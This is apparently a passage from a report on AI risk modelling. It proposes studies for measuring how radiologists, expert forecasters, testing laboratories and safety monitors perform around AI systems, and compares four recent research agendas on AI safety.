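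A hospital can't use any of these percentages directly in its risk model, because the laboratory experiments include too many wrong suggestions. In the mammography experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. A radiologist who sees one wrong suggestion in 20 might trust the system more, but the experiment can't show how much more.

Hospitals could measure this in ordinary work. For a random half of X-rays, radiologists would read the image without seeing the software's score or the image's place on the list. Researchers would then compare how often radiologists failed, with and without the score, on X-rays that the software had missed. If the true failure rates were 20% without the score and 40% with it, a study would need about 160 such X-rays for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The invented hospital has 13 a year, so it would need about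 12 years, but twenty such hospitals could finish in under eight months.

### Checking the experts and the instruments

Few experts who supply estimates for risk models have had their past predictions scored. Scoring is slow because the events they are asked about are rare. Suppose one expert gives each of a series of unrelated events a 1% chance, another gives 5%, and the second is right. On average, about 73 events are needed before the results favour the second expert by 20 to one. If the forecasts were 20% and 60%, and 60% was right, about eight events would be enough. Organisers should therefore score experts on fairly common events first.

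Using several language models in place of a panel may add little to using one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three models' forecasting errors on 568 questions. These correlations probably overstate the models' shared flaws. If three forecasters all correctly give a coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors will be identical on every toss, a correlation of 1, even though none of them made a mistake. A fairer study would compare the models with skilled human forecasters on the same questions. Insurers could start this work, since the outcomes of many of their forecasts are known within a policy year.

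Sector risk models also need research on how much test scores vary between laboratories. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that measurement in AI risk assessment generally lacks standardisation, repeatability and precision. Other sciences usually address this by sending the same sample to many laboratories. For AI, ten laboratories could each test the same fixed version of a model five times, following the same written instructions. Suppose the standard deviation is one point for repeated scores within a laboratory and three points between laboratories. Two equally good products tested in different laboratories would then typically differ by four or five points, so a buyer should ignore a three-point lead.

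Comparing results across laboratories can't show that a test measures the right thing. Ten laboratories could agree on a model's "deception" score even if the score reflects how well the model follows instructions.

### Four research agendas

Four groups have recently recommended directions for research, starting from different problems. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) deals mainly with physical systems such as cars and robots. Its most useful proposal for risk modelling is a new kind of benchmark, which divides a task into scenarios and states how severe the harm could be in each. To pass, a system would have to keep risk below a limit across a range of possible mixes of scenarios. The invented hospital's software would need to pass both before and after the surgical ward opened.

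The 2025 Singapore Consensus, which drew on over 100 participants from 11 countries, covers general-purpose AI and puts more weight on measurement, field tests and forecasting. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, adds society's ability to withstand failures as a separate area, because prevention has gaps. It also acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and more research won't fix the failure to use them.

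Ziosi and colleagues, at Oxford and elsewhere, follow the steps of ordinary risk management and name who should work on each problem, but deliberately offer no solutions. They come closest to asking for the inputs discussed here, including data linking where a model is used to what happens there.

Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British engineering safety charity, considers the widest range of harms. Its review of 333 sources, *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), includes harm to the people who label data and to communities near mines and data centres. A companion paper by the same team, *Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI* (2026), recommends transparency along the whole supply chain. Both are midpoint papers for a *Foresight Review on the Safe Adoption of AI* that the foundation expected to launch in June 2026.

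All four groups want whole systems assessed in the settings where they are used and monitored after deployment. They disagree about general-purpose models. The National Academies judged language models not yet ready for safety-critical uses, and Coldicutt and colleagues suggest that narrow systems may be easier to assure. The Singapore and Oxford groups take general-purpose AI as given and ask how to manage it. The groups also differ on how far to rely on numbers. The 2025 Singapore Consensus calls for better quantitative methods, Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can seem more precise than they are, and Coldicutt and colleagues doubt that ordinary cost-benefit analysis suits harms that take years to appear.

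Dependence between failures deserves more attention than it gets. Ziosi and colleagues ask for risk models that capture it. But the National Academies don't include joint failures among their ten research gaps, even though engineers of physical systems rely heavily on backups. This gap is one of the easier ones to fill, since it mostly requires running existing systems on the same cases and keeping the results.

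Sectors can share some of this research. Adelard, writing for the nuclear regulator, notes that several of the research needs it found apply to the whole AI industry. A hospital study can show reactor operators which kinds of checks on an AI tend to fail when the AI does, though it can't give them a failure rate.

| Sector | Missing input | Feasible study |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | How often readers fail on cases the software missed | Hide the score on a random half of X-rays at 20 hospitals |
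| Road transport | Whether simulator scores predict crashes | Publish a forecast for each software version, then count crashes per million miles |
| Aviation | Near misses per hour of AI use | Add the AI version and hours of use to confidential incident reports |
| Banking | How well validation results predict losses | Compare old validation reports with later defaults, including for retired models |
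| Insurance | How many customers one faulty model could affect | Ask for the base model at each renewal and pool the answers between insurers |
| Nuclear power | Joint failures of an AI component and its monitor | Run both offline on the same recorded and simulated plant data |
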